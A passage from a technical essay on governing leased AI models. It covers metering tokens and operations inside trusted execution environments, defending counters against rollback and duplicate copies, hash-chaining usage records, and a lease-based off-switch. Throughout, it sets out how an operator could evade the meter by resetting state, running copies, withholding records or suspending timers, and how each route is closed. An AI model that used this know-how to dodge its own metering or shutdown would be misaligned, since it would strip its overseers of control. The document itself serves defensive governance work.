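| Cached tokens | Cache manager | The cost of consulting stored results later |
| Output tokens | Generation loop | Hidden reasoning, if the meter looks only at the returned answer |
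| Reasoning tokens | Generation loop, labelled by phase | Whether the reasoning was needed |
| Processor time | Around each call to the model | Differences between chips, and pauses imposed by the host |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculated from the token counts | Whatever the formula leaves out |

The safest place for a custodian to put the counter is the loop that runs the model, since every token must pass through it. A counter in the front end misses any request that enters another way, such as through a batch interface or a forgotten test endpoint.

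If the meter adds up a request's tokens only when the request finishes, an operator can read the answer as it streams out and avoid the count by cancelling just before the end. TokenProv prevents this by counting the prefill positions that the model has completed, which may be fewer than the input contains, and by requiring a receipt for calls that fail or abort after the provider has accepted them. Each retry gets a new identifier, so the operator can't pass it off as the first attempt. If the server returns a stored response without running the model, the token count is zero.

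### A sample usage record

TokenProv issues a receipt for each call because customers have to match calls to charges. A custodian usually needs only hourly totals, which also reveal less about individual users. The hypothetical record below adapts the fields of TokenProv's receipts to a leased model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Program measurement | Hash of the approved image |
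| Model, tokenizer and serving rules | One hash for each |
| Machine | Chip identity from the attestation |
| Period | 5 December 2026, 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Record number | 4,812, with a hash of record 4,811 |
| Requests | 9,600 accepted: 9,420 completed, 180 aborted |
| Input tokens processed | 24,000,000 |
| Input tokens reused from the cache | 61,000,000 |
| Tokens newly stored in the cache | 20,000,000 |
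| Reasoning tokens | 11,500,000 |
| Answer tokens | 6,200,000 |
| Estimated operations | 8.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Signature | Made with a key held inside the TEE |

The hashes give the numbers a fixed meaning. Two tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a change in the caching rules can move millions of tokens from one row to another. Some services return part of the reasoning to the user, so the last two token rows could overlap unless the serving rules assign those tokens to one row. If the custodian charges for use, the record should also name the price list version. Du and colleagues fix that version before the call runs. The record number and the hash of the previous record are meant to expose gaps, but by themselves they do not stop an operator from restoring an old counter or running a second copy.

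Signing these records adds little overhead if the program limits how often it requests a hardware attestation. A fresh attestation for every inference would be slow, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which suggests two faster methods. The program can create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest that key once, and use it to sign all later records. It can also combine many records in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs until a single hash remains, and obtain one attestation for the whole batch.

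Du and colleagues measured the overhead of the whole record-keeping process on five models. With signed receipts, throughput was 94.4 to 107.4 percent of that of a server without TokenProv (the values above 100 presumably reflect noise), and each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing outside the model. A provider without a TEE can instead prove mathematically that its count follows from the computation. Such proofs are slow to make, so TokenProv lets the provider commit to the evidence immediately and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proof cut the processing time while the user waits from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

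### From tokens to arithmetic operations

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing models, because a token costs far more on a large model than on a small one. A rule of thumb converts them. When a model processes a token, nearly every parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about

*C* ≈ 2*N* operations per token,

where *N* is the number of active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, *N* is much smaller than the total. The model in NVIDIA's speed tests, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, activates only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, as its name indicates. Using the total would overstate the work by a factor of 23.

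The largest omission is attention, the step in which each token consults the ones before it. Suppose a model has *L* layers of width *d*. In each layer, the token at position *t* is compared with *t* earlier tokens, which takes about 2*dt* operations, and combining the results takes another 2*dt*. Attention therefore adds roughly 4*Ldt* operations, and it equals the 2*N* term when

*t* = *N* / (2*Ld*).

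For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,000, attention takes as much computation per token as the simple rule counts once the context reaches about 78,000 tokens. From that point on in a long document or agent session, the rule misses at least half the work for each token, unless the model limits how far back attention reaches.

The 2*N* rule also leaves out several smaller factors. Reused input tokens don't require the 2*N* operations again, but later tokens still attend to them. Many servers speed up generation by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, and the rejected drafts never appear in the output. The rule also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. A custodian knows its model's architecture and can build a fuller formula into the meter. An outside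 auditor often does not know *N* and has to rely on the custodian's figure or inspect the model's configuration.

#### A worked example

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that processes a billion tokens a day, not counting cached ones. This is the rate in the sample record. The meter reports

2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a day.

Now suppose the operator runs it on 100 GPUs, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, they could nominally perform

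100 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

The meter accounts for about 2 percent of that capacity. Low utilisation is normal for this kind of work, so the gap does not by itself show that the operator is using the other 98 percent for something else.

Generating text usually keeps a GPU's memory busier than its arithmetic units, because the GPU has to read the active weights from memory to produce each token. Suppose each weight occupies one byte, and the GPU can read 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes and perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. It could then perform 250 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, but a single conversation needs only two operations per weight. The utilisation of the arithmetic units therefore can't exceed 0.8 percent, however efficient the software is.

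Servers improve on this by generating for many users at once, so that each weight they read serves the whole batch. With *B* conversations the ceiling rises to 2*B*/250, or about 13 percent for a batch of 16. A batch of 125 would in theory keep the arithmetic units fully occupied. In practice each conversation also has its own cache to read, which the others can't share, and in a mixture-of-experts model the tokens in a batch need different experts, so the GPU has to read more weights. Waiting to fill a large batch also delays responses. Demand also varies, so an operator that buys enough GPUs for Monday morning will leave most of them idle on Sunday night. Prefill uses the hardware much better because it handles many tokens together, so two operators with the same token total can have quite different utilisation if one mostly reads documents and the other mostly writes them.

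The custodian can better estimate how many hours the metered work should take by timing the same image on the same hardware with a similar mix of traffic. Even with this estimate, the custodian cannot tell an idle GPU from one doing unmetered work.

Another advantage of counting operations is that lawmakers already use the unit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the emerging British rules, and finds that all apply to training and none mentions inference. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The leased model in the example would need about 137 years of metered use to reach that figure, so an inference threshold could not simply copy the one for training.

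### Why run time is hard to measure

A meter for a leased model should count work instead of processor time, because charges based on time are difficult to verify. Processor time looks simpler, since it needs no tokenizer or formula, and cloud companies have long charged by it, but researchers have struggled for years to make those charges verifiable.

One approach is to watch the program from outside. *VERICOUNT*, by Tople, Park and colleagues, describes ALIBI, which runs an observer in the hypervisor, below the customer's operating system. ALIBI uses nested virtualisation, in which one hypervisor runs inside another, and a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that records which software a machine started. The customer then has to trust a Linux kernel and the KVM hypervisor, which is a lot of code to trust just to measure usage.

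Tople and colleagues also object that an isolated outside observer can measure resource use accurately and still produce the wrong bill. A host that wants to inflate the bill can start extra copies of the customer's program, replay its inputs, or crash it and run it again, and the observer will count resources the customer never asked for. Their system, VeriCount, therefore puts the accounting engine in an SGX enclave together with the application. A compiler inserts calls to the engine wherever the program enters or leaves the enclave, and a sandbox keeps the application from altering the totals. Before the program runs, a verifier checks that all the calls are present. VeriCount adds only 542 lines to the code that both sides must trust, and it slowed programs on real SGX hardware by 3.62 percent on average.

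VeriCount's weakness is its clock, a service that Intel supplied with SGX and that gives the time in whole seconds. Goltzsche and colleagues point out that each reading passes through the host's software, so a host can delay it and make a run look longer than it was. VeriCount's results also depend heavily on how it classifies time. For a web server that answered 10,000 requests, the operating system recorded 16 seconds of the program's own time and less than one second of system services. VeriCount recorded 5 seconds of program time and 13 seconds of system services, because it counts all time outside the enclave as system services.

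#### The S-FaaS stopwatch

In *S-FaaS*, a system for metering short cloud functions, Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2018) explain that the hypervisor can alter the value an enclave sees when it reads the processor's cycle counter. The host can also interrupt an enclave between any two instructions and resume it after any delay. The processor restores the enclave's state, so the program inside doesn't detect the interruption. Even a perfect clock would therefore count the pauses as part of the program's running time.

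S-FaaS gets around this by building a stopwatch out of a second thread:

1. A worker thread runs the customer's function while a timer thread counts through a loop of known length. Each complete loop is one tick.
2. The worker leaves a marker in the area of memory where the processor saves a thread's state during an interruption.
3. The timer checks the marker at the start of each tick, inside a hardware transaction. The processor cancels such a transaction if anything changes the memory it has read.
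4. If the host interrupts the worker, the processor writes the worker's saved state over the marker. The transaction fails and the unfinished tick does not count.
5. When the worker resumes, a small routine puts the marker back and the timer starts again.

The measured time cannot exceed the actual time. Metering slowed a set of benchmark programs by 5.3 to 6.3 percent, and the stopwatch also occupies one of the two threads on a processor core. Goltzsche and colleagues object that it doubles the processor time needed and suits only single-threaded programs.

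The host can still stop S-FaaS from counting time by suspending the timer thread and leaving the worker running. Alder and colleagues accept this because their host sells computing time and would lose money from a low count. The operator of a leased model benefits from a low count, so it would suspend the timer.

A design that resists one kind of cheating therefore fails against the other. A custodian needs a measure that the operator can't lower. Total elapsed time comes closer to this if the chip has a clock that the hypervisor can't influence, as AMD's newer processors do. Pausing the program then only increases the recorded time. But elapsed time is a poor measure of use, because a model that waits for requests all day records the same 24 hours as one that is never idle.

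#### Counting instructions instead

AccTEE, Goltzsche and colleagues' system, counts instructions instead of measuring time. It takes programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format designed for web browsers, and divides them into blocks that always run from beginning to end. At the end of each block, it inserts code that adds the number of instructions in the block to a counter. The same job with the same input then gives the same count on any processor, and pausing the program doesn't change it. The program can't tamper with the counter, because WebAssembly code can change a variable of this kind only by naming it, and AccTEE picks a name that the program doesn't use.

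Counting every block separately is slow, so AccTEE merges additions where it can. If a loop executes the same instructions on every pass, for instance, the program waits until the loop ends and then multiplies the count for one pass by the number of passes. On an image-recognition program in SGX, this reduced the metering overhead from 34 to 4 percent. The overhead also averaged 4 percent across a suite of 29 numerical programs, and metering slowed no workload by more than 10 percent. Running in SGX slowed the suite much more, roughly doubling its run time.

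Some instructions take longer to run than others, so AccTEE assigns them weights. Most take fewer than 10 processor cycles, but the time needed to read memory depends on the order in which a program reads it and can vary by a factor of up to 1,700. Goltzsche and colleagues could not predict this variation, so they used an estimate based on peak memory use instead.

AccTEE cannot meter a large language model directly, because most of the computation runs on GPUs, not in WebAssembly. But the token meter applies the same idea. Each pass through the generation loop takes a roughly known amount of computation, which the program adds to a running total. Both this total and AccTEE's count stay the same when the host pauses the machine, and both become less exact when memory becomes the bottleneck.

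### GPU performance counters are switched off

GPUs contain performance counters that record what the chip does, such as how much arithmetic it performs and how much data it moves. These counters would be an obvious check on the token meter, but according to NVIDIA, the H100 disables all of them in confidential mode. The H100 also has a normal mode without this protection and a developer mode, CC-DevTools, which turns the counters back on but turns off the security protections.

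The restriction exists because counters can leak secrets. Someone who can see how hard each part of a chip is working can infer something about the data or the program, which is a side-channel attack. NVIDIA had already stopped ordinary users from reading the counters on unprotected GPUs after researchers showed in 2018 that such attacks were practical, as its help page on the error *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains. For a leased model, the secrets are the custodian's weights and the users' prompts.

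An operator could try to bypass the protections by starting the GPU in developer mode. Communications of the ACM reports that this mode shows up in the attestation report, so the custodian's key server can withhold the key.

Timing the GPU from inside the TEE does not work well either. Programs normally do this by placing markers in the stream of work and measuring the time between them. In its guide to confidential mode, NVIDIA (2025) rates that function "Inaccurate. Not recommended", both for a single GPU and for the eight-GPU mode on Hopper, and adds that firewalls block profiling tools such as Nsight Systems. The meter therefore has to calculate the number of operations from the serving software's count of tokens sent through the model. Counters designed for governance, with matching access rules, would have to be part of a future chip.

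### Operators who under-report and providers who over-bill

The operator of a leased model gains from a low count, because it pays less or stays within its allowance. Most recent research on token metering is about the opposite problem, where a provider reports too many tokens to a customer. Many of the same methods apply to both, but evidence that rules out overcounting does not always rule out undercounting.

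Hidden reasoning has made over-billing a practical concern because providers charge for it but typically show the customer only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a call used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could see about a ninth of the output billed. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a provider can over-bill. In naive inflation, the provider overstates the token count. In adaptive inflation, it pads the reasoning with irrelevant text, generating real tokens that are of no use to the customer.

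Showing the text does not fully solve the problem, because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that any price per token gives providers a reason to misreport which sequence the model produced. They show that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes this incentive. Pricing a leased model this way would let the operator check the charge for visible text without a tokenizer, but not the charge for reasoning that nobody outside the TEE can read. Character counts also reflect computation less accurately than token counts.

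Several groups have tried to audit hidden tokens without access to the model. *Predictive Auditing* estimates from the prompt and the answer how long the reasoning should have been, then compares that with the bill. These estimates have to allow for a lot of error because similar questions can need very different amounts of reasoning. The provider also usually supplies some of the evidence. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing audits can miss over-reporting that averages 1,469 percent in one setting. Its proposed remedy is evidence the provider doesn't control, such as attestation from a TEE, cryptographic proofs, or a third party that repeats the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) moves in that direction by using verifiable computation to check both the model's identity and the bill while keeping the model secret.

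The token meter in a leased model's TEE is evidence of this sort, so it defeats both naive inflation and naive under-reporting. It does not defeat padding, because it correctly counts useless reasoning that the model really generated. Du and colleagues note that a correctly billed job may contain redundant calls.

An operator that resells access to the model has an incentive to report few tokens to the custodian and many to its customers. If the TEE issues the same signed records to both, the operator can't give them different counts, and a false count that helped it with one would hurt it with the other.

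The operator also has reason to distrust the meter, because the custodian wrote it, and a custodian that charges by the token profits when the meter overcounts. VeriCount assumes that both the customer and the cloud company might cheat, and the same assumption fits here. The operator can review the source code and send test prompts to check the meter's counts of input and visible output against its own. It can't count hidden reasoning tokens itself, so for those it has to rely on its review of the code.

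TokenProv has a safeguard that a leased model usually lacks. When a broker passes a call to a provider, both sign the handover and keep a copy. If the broker later omits the call from its account, the provider can produce its copy to show the auditor that a receipt is missing. This works because the provider and the broker have different interests. When a ministry or a company leases a model for its own staff, the users, the administrators and the owner of the machine all belong to the operator, and nobody else holds a second copy of the records. Ansari, who rated twenty ways of governing inference, found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. In that case the custodian can learn about past use only from the records that the program inside the TEE produces, and only if those records survive on the operator's machine and reach the custodian.

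## Keeping the count from being reset, copied or withheld

The meter keeps its total in protected memory, which is erased when the machine restarts, so the meter has to save the total on the operator's disk. The operator could then give the meter an older version of the file, start two copies of the meter from the same file, or withhold the usage records. None of this requires breaking the encryption or the TEE, so the meter needs other defences.

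### Why a signed file can be out of date

Suppose a custodian allows an operator 100 million tokens. On Monday the program saves a file recording that 90 million are left, and on Friday it saves another recording that 5 million are left. It encrypts and signs both with keys that only the approved program can obtain. If the machine restarts on Saturday and the host supplies Monday's file, the file decrypts correctly and its signature is valid. The signature proves that the program wrote the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is the latest one. Dating the files doesn't help, because nothing in the restarted program's memory shows that a later file exists.

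*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues) distinguishes such a rollback from an ordinary replay, in which someone resends an old message to a recipient whose own memory is intact. A nonce defeats a replay because the recipient still has a record of the nonce it sent. A rollback returns the recipient's memory itself to an earlier state.

Usage limits are especially vulnerable to a host restoring old state. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, whose users can protect a backed-up secret with a short PIN. A program in a TEE counts wrong guesses and stops after a few, but this limit fails if the host can restore an earlier count.

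*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a subtler problem in studies of sensitive data, where a budget caps how much the published results may reveal about any one person. An earlier system checked the budget only before releasing a result, so after a rollback someone could repeat the computation and learn from its running time, even if no result came out. *MammothDP* checks the budget before computing. An inference meter should likewise deduct tokens before it runs the model, because a power cut between the run and the deduction would otherwise leave that use unrecorded.

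The saved file needs something to compare itself against: a number that survives a restart and that the operator cannot lower.

### Counters in the operator's machine

A monotonic counter is a hardware register that software can raise but never lower. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If the file contains 12 and the counter stands at 16, the file is out of date and the program stops.

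Such counters were slow and short-lived. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested the counters Intel supplied with SGX. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory behind it wore out after 1.05 million writes. The operator in the earlier sample record, with 9,600 requests an hour, would wear out the memory in four and a half days by writing once per request. Writing once an hour would make it last about 120 years, but a restart could then erase up to an hour of use from the count. The counters also did not reliably survive maintenance, such as reinstalling Intel's support software, which is a serious defect when the operator does the maintenance.

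The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) had similar limits. According to Parno and colleagues, the standard required it to support only one counter increment every five seconds. Its general-purpose storage took 34 to 82 milliseconds per write and was expected to last about 100,000 writes, so writing once per second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. *CRISP* (2024) recommends instead the replay-protected area of eMMC flash storage, which lasts much longer and responds faster.

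Many servers no longer have a built-in counter. Intel removed SGX counters from its Linux software, and some developers use a TPM instead (Intel, *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*). Confidential virtual machines, which large models need, have no local hardware counter (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026, *CVM-Store*).

#### Crashes that look like rollbacks

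If the power fails after the program raises the counter but before it saves the file, the counter is ahead of every saved file, and the program can never start again. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that the program cannot distinguish this accident from a rollback, so an honest operator may be accused of one.

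A design that reduces wear on the hardware counter can make a system more vulnerable to crashes. PALÆMON, the system in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), starts only if the version number *v* in its database equals the hardware counter *c*. It then increments *c* before accepting any request, so *v* < *c* while it runs. This wears the counter once per start instead of once per update, but a crash while PALÆMON is running leaves the database one version behind, and it can't restart until the two numbers match again.

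*Memoir* solves this by using the TPM to store a running hash of every request the program has received. After a crash, the program may repeat only the last request included in the hash. Because the program is deterministic, repeating the request gives the same answer and reveals nothing new. This method added 76 milliseconds to each request. Another version, which uses a backup power supply, writes to the TPM only twice per boot.

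Language-model servers are rarely deterministic, since they usually pick each token partly at random. A meter can recover from a crash more easily because it doesn't need to repeat anything. If it deducts tokens in advance, it can count an interrupted request as used. The operator then loses a few tokens in each crash, at no loss to the custodian.

A hardware counter is also tied to one machine, so the budget is lost if the motherboard fails. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a way to carry counter values to a new machine as offsets and end the program if they do not load correctly. For a leased model, the custodian could authorise such a move, so it might as well keep the counter too.

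### A counter on the custodian's server

The custodian's server can store the number and hash of the latest saved state. Adapting the protocol by Angel and colleagues, the program updates it as follows:

1. The program writes its new state to disk together with the number *c* + 1 and its own signature.
2. It sends the number and a hash of the state to the server.
3. The server checks that its own number is *c*, stores the new entry and returns a signed receipt.
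4. The program continues only if the receipt is valid.

After a restart, the program sends the server a fresh nonce and gets back the latest number and hash, signed together with the nonce. It accepts the file on disk if the number and hash match. If the power failed between the first two steps, the file is exactly one number ahead of the server, and the program can finish the update instead of locking itself out.

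Sommer and colleagues warn that a counter alone does not help if a modified program can claim it, so the server must also check a program's attestation before letting it resume from a saved state. They also describe a trade-off in how often a program contacts the server. If it does so at every write, a rollback can undo at most one write. Grouping writes makes the program wait less often, but a crash can then return it to the end of the last completed group.

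This arrangement suits a leased model because the custodian has no reason to lower the count. The custodian might have a reason to raise it, so the program signs each entry to prevent the custodian from inventing use. The weakness is that the arrangement depends on the connection, as AIGovTool does if it checks every request.

Some rollbacks are legitimate, such as when an operator restores a backup after a disk fails. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues for rollbacks that are authorised and auditable. If the custodian has its own server, it can approve a restored file and still treat everything it had already granted as used.

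### A counter held by a group of TEEs

If the custodian's server is too far away or too unreliable, several TEEs can store the counter value for one another. In ROTE, a program that updates its state sends the new value to protected programs on other machines. After a restart, it retrieves the value from them.

The size of the group depends on how many failures it must survive. Suppose up to *f* machines may be compromised and up to *u* unreachable. ROTE uses

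*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines, and each update must reach *n* − *u* = *f* + *u* + 1 of them. Any two sets of that size share at least *f* + 1 machines, so whoever the program asks after a restart, at least one uncompromised machine saw the latest update. Tolerating one machine of each kind takes a group of four. On a local network, Matetic and colleagues measured an update time of 1 to 2 milliseconds. For groups spread over distant sites, it rose to hundreds of milliseconds.

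Nimble makes the protected part as small as possible. Ordinary cloud storage keeps the history, and small programs in TEEs, called endorsers, hold only the latest entry of each log in memory. When a client asks for the latest entry, a majority of the endorsers must sign it together with the client's nonce. Their code has no function for returning to an earlier entry, and an endorser that crashes cannot resume its old role. The trusted code is about 2,300 lines long, and Angel and colleagues proved the safety of the core protocol with a program verifier. With storage in memory, the median delay was under 2.5 milliseconds. With Microsoft's replicated Azure Table storage, appending an entry took 30 to 40 milliseconds.

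Nimble fails the way a meter should. If it permanently loses a majority of its endorsers, it stops, and only the customer can authorise a restart from an older snapshot.

Replication alone is not enough. *Chimera* (2026) names commercial services that keep replicated state inside TEEs, including Signal's key-recovery service and Azure's confidential ledger, but reports that most such systems do not account for rollback of the members' own state. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) addresses rollback for whole disks by replicating them, but a meter needs less than that if its state fits in a few hundred bytes.

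For a leased model, who owns the machines in the group matters more than which protocol they run. Most of this research concerns cloud customers, and *Nimble* excludes attackers with physical access. An operator that runs every member in its own data centre can switch them all off together. According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to violate integrity in ROTE is to reset all the participating machines to their initial state. A custodian therefore needs enough members outside the operator's control that the operator's own machines can never form a valid set. The delay then depends on the distance to those outside machines, so the group loses much of its speed advantage over a single server, though it still prevents any single failure from stopping the model.

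### One budget, two running copies

Checking the counter only when the program starts does not prevent duplication. Suppose Friday's file, with 5 million tokens left, is the latest. If two copies of the program start from it, the file matches the counter both times, and each copy can use 5 million tokens.

Attestation does not reveal the duplicate, because both copies have the same measurement. Alder and colleagues deliberately designed the metering system S-FaaS this way. All its worker enclaves share one measurement and may share one set of signing keys, so any worker can take any job. Gloria Z notes that confidential virtual machines on the same computer cannot access information about each other, so the copies cannot find each other and an outside party has to keep track of them.

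PALÆMON's startup rule prevents duplicates on a single machine. The first copy raises the machine's counter, which makes the second copy's file out of date, so the second copy exits. But a second machine has its own counter, so the rule doesn't stop a copy from running there, and most operators of large models have more than one server.

A custodian can cover all of them by giving each running copy its own identity, based on the fresh key pair from the attestation exchange. The program must never save the private key to disk, or two copies could load it. The custodian's server registers the public key and gives the copy a serial number. The copy then signs every budget request and usage record. The server can allow only one active copy and retire it when a new one registers, or it can allow several and list them.

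ReplicaTEE, a research system from NEC Laboratories Europe, keeps such a register for cloud programs. A provisioning service records each start and stop in replicated storage, so it always controls how many enclaves of an application are running. This works as long as attackers control fewer than a set number of the storage machines. Stops are harder to record accurately than starts, because a machine that loses power can't report that it has stopped. The server has to allow for the possibility that the missing copy is still running, at least until its permission expires.

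A single budget server makes duplicates mostly harmless even when nobody counts them correctly. The budget never sits in a file on the operator's disk. The server holds it and hands out blocks, subtracting each block from the total before sending it. If the total is *B* and the blocks are *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the server ensures that

*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ *B*,

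however many copies ask. Two copies just use up the budget twice as fast. Each block names the public key of the copy it is for and has its own number, so no other copy can spend it and the same copy can't spend it twice. When a copy crashes, its unfinished block counts as used.

The overhead is small. At the rate in the sample record, about 42 million processed tokens an hour, a block of one million lasts nearly a minute and a half, and each block needs only one message. The program can request the next block before it finishes the current one, so users never wait.

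*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists single-instance enforcement among the hardware measures against covert large-scale deployment. This measure controls only copies of the approved program and has no effect on a model that runs entirely unmetered.

### Linking the records in a chain

The budget server limits use, but the custodian also wants to know how many requests were made, when, and how large they were. It needs records for this, and they reach it through the operator. S-FaaS can return its signed measurements as late as the end of a billing period because its host profits from delivering them, but the operator of a leased model may prefer to withhold some.

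A hash chain makes most losses visible. The program builds it like this:

1. It starts from a value *h*<sub>0</sub> that the custodian knows, such as a hash of the copy's public key and serial number.
2. At the end of each period it writes a record with the next sequence number *t*.
3. It computes *h*<sub>*t*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, record<sub>*t*</sub>), so each hash depends on the new record and on every record before it.
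4. It signs the pair (*t*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>).

The custodian recomputes the chain from the records it receives and compares its last value with the signed pair. Sommer and colleagues recommend a similar design for audit logs, with a counter and a message authentication code (MAC) in each entry. A MAC is faster than a signature, but anyone who can check one can also forge one, so signatures are better where the custodian and the operator might have a dispute.

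#### A worked example

A real hash is too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number of tokens in millions, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> = 123.

| Record | Tokens (millions) | 37 × previous hash + tokens | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4,591 | 591 |
| 2 | 55 | 21,922 | 922 |
| 3 | 30 | 34,144 | 144 |
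| 4 | 60 | 5,388 | 388 |

The program signs (4, 388). The records add up to 185 million tokens.

If someone changes record 2 from 55 to 5, the custodian's calculation gives 872, then 294, then 938. The signed value is 388, so the custodian knows the log is false.

Now suppose record 2 is missing. The sequence jumps from 1 to 3, and the hashes come out as 591, 897 and 249. Renumbering the remaining records doesn't help, because the signature covers four records and the custodian has only three. A patient forger could find other numbers that end in 388 with the toy hash, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a standard hash such as SHA-256.

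A missing last record, however, can't be detected from the log alone. Suppose record 4 never arrives, and the custodian receives records 1 to 3 with the earlier signed pair (3, 144). Every number and hash matches, so the custodian sees a valid log of 125 million tokens, with no sign of the other 60 million.

#### Making silence visible

One remedy is to require a record every hour, including hours with no use. If record 4 is missing, the custodian notices at the end of the fourth hour. The custodian can also send a nonce at any time and ask for the latest signed hash. A running program can return only the true latest hash in its chain, so the operator can only pass on the response or block it.

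But a missing report could still mean a power cut, a network fault or 60 million tokens of withheld use.

The stronger remedy makes further use depend on an acknowledged report. The custodian returns a signed receipt for (*t*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>) for each record, and the program may process at most *A* tokens beyond the last record for which it has a receipt. When this is combined with the budget server, the server issues a new block only after the previous one has been reported. If the operator withholds record 4, the model stops once it has used up its remaining allowance.

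The custodian can then put limits on the true figure even when reports are missing:

reported use ≤ actual use ≤ total of the blocks granted.

It can charge for the upper figure until the missing records turn up, which removes the financial reason for withholding them.

Choosing *A* means choosing how long an outage the model should survive. If the program processes *r* tokens an hour, reports every *T* hours and should withstand an outage of *d* hours, it needs

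*A* ≥ *r* × (*T* + *d*).

At 42 million tokens an hour, with hourly reports and a tolerated outage of two hours, *A* is about 126 million tokens. An operator that destroyed its records could hide the details of that much use from the custodian. If it had to report on each block of one million tokens, it could hide far less, but a brief network fault would halt the model.

The custodian could also lose records on purpose, so an outside auditor needs one more safeguard. Gloria Z suggests that the metering program append a summary of its work to a tamper-evident public log at regular intervals. This prevents the custodian and operator from later agreeing on a shorter history than the one they published.

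### Delay, outages and the most that can go unreported

The table compares the designs for a single running copy. The counter designs in the first four rows keep the count from being reset only if the operator cannot reset the counter itself, and they do not make the operator deliver any records.

| Design | Delay per request | If the outside network fails | Most use that can go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
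| Signed file, no counter | Almost none | Continues | No limit |
| SGX counter, raised for each request | 80–250 ms | Continues | The whole remaining budget |
| Memoir, using a TPM | 76 ms | Continues | The whole remaining budget |
| ROTE or Nimble, no acknowledged reports | 1–2 ms (ROTE, local) to 30–40 ms (Nimble, Azure Table) | Continues while enough members are reachable | The whole remaining budget |
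| Custodian approves each request | One network round trip | Stops at the next request | The requests in progress |
| Blocks from the custodian, with acknowledged reports | Almost none | Continues until the block runs out | One block, or two if the program fetches the next one early |

For an operator with a working connection, blocks with acknowledged reports are the best choice. They need no special counter hardware, add almost no delay and let the custodian set the maximum loss in advance. That maximum grows in proportion to the number of copies, so the server should also cap how many blocks are outstanding at once.

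A site that is kept offline on purpose, such as a military site, cannot work this way. Its custodian has to load a larger budget at the start and rely on a local counter, or on a group of TEEs, some of which a third party keeps locked up. Inspectors can collect the chained records when they visit. Use of the entire loaded budget can go unreported between visits, so the custodian should load no more than it is willing to leave unaccounted for.

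## An off-switch that works by withholding permission

The token blocks that protect the count also give the custodian an off-switch. If the program can run only on blocks that the custodian grants, it stops soon after the custodian refuses to grant another. A stop command would be less reliable because the operator can keep it from getting through.

Researchers who design off-switches for chips have reached the same conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that enforce rules about their own use. It describes refusing to renew a time-limited licence as the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) adds that a chip may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Its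 design therefore uses a dead man's switch, like the control on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

A leased model runs only while it has a valid lease, a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of use. Sending a stop message is still worthwhile, because an honest operator will let it through and the model will stop at once. But the custodian has to plan for the message never arriving.

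### Granting, renewing and ending a lease

Petrie's design puts the exchange into circuits on the chip itself. Adapted to a program in a TEE, and combined with the usage records, it could run as follows:

1. The program notes the time on its clock, *t*<sub>0</sub>, and generates a nonce *n*.
2. It sends the custodian a signed request with *n*, its public key *pk*, a hash of the model, a fresh attestation report and its latest usage record.
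3. The custodian checks that this copy is on its register, that it still approves the program and firmware versions, and that no usage records are missing. It also checks that nobody has decided to stop this model or this customer.
4. If everything is in order, the custodian signs a lease (*pk*, *n*, model, *L*, *A*), where *L* is a time limit and *A* is a token limit.
5. The program checks the signature against the custodian's public key, which is part of the measured image. It also checks that the lease names its own key, its own model and its most recent nonce.
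6. The new lease replaces the old one. The program may run until its clock shows *t*<sub>0</sub> + *L*, or until it has processed *A* tokens since sending the request, whichever comes first. It checks both limits inside the generation loop.
7. Well before the lease ends, the program goes back to step 1.
8. If the lease ends without a replacement, the program refuses new requests, halts those in progress and signs a final usage record. It then erases the weights, their key and the users' conversations from memory.

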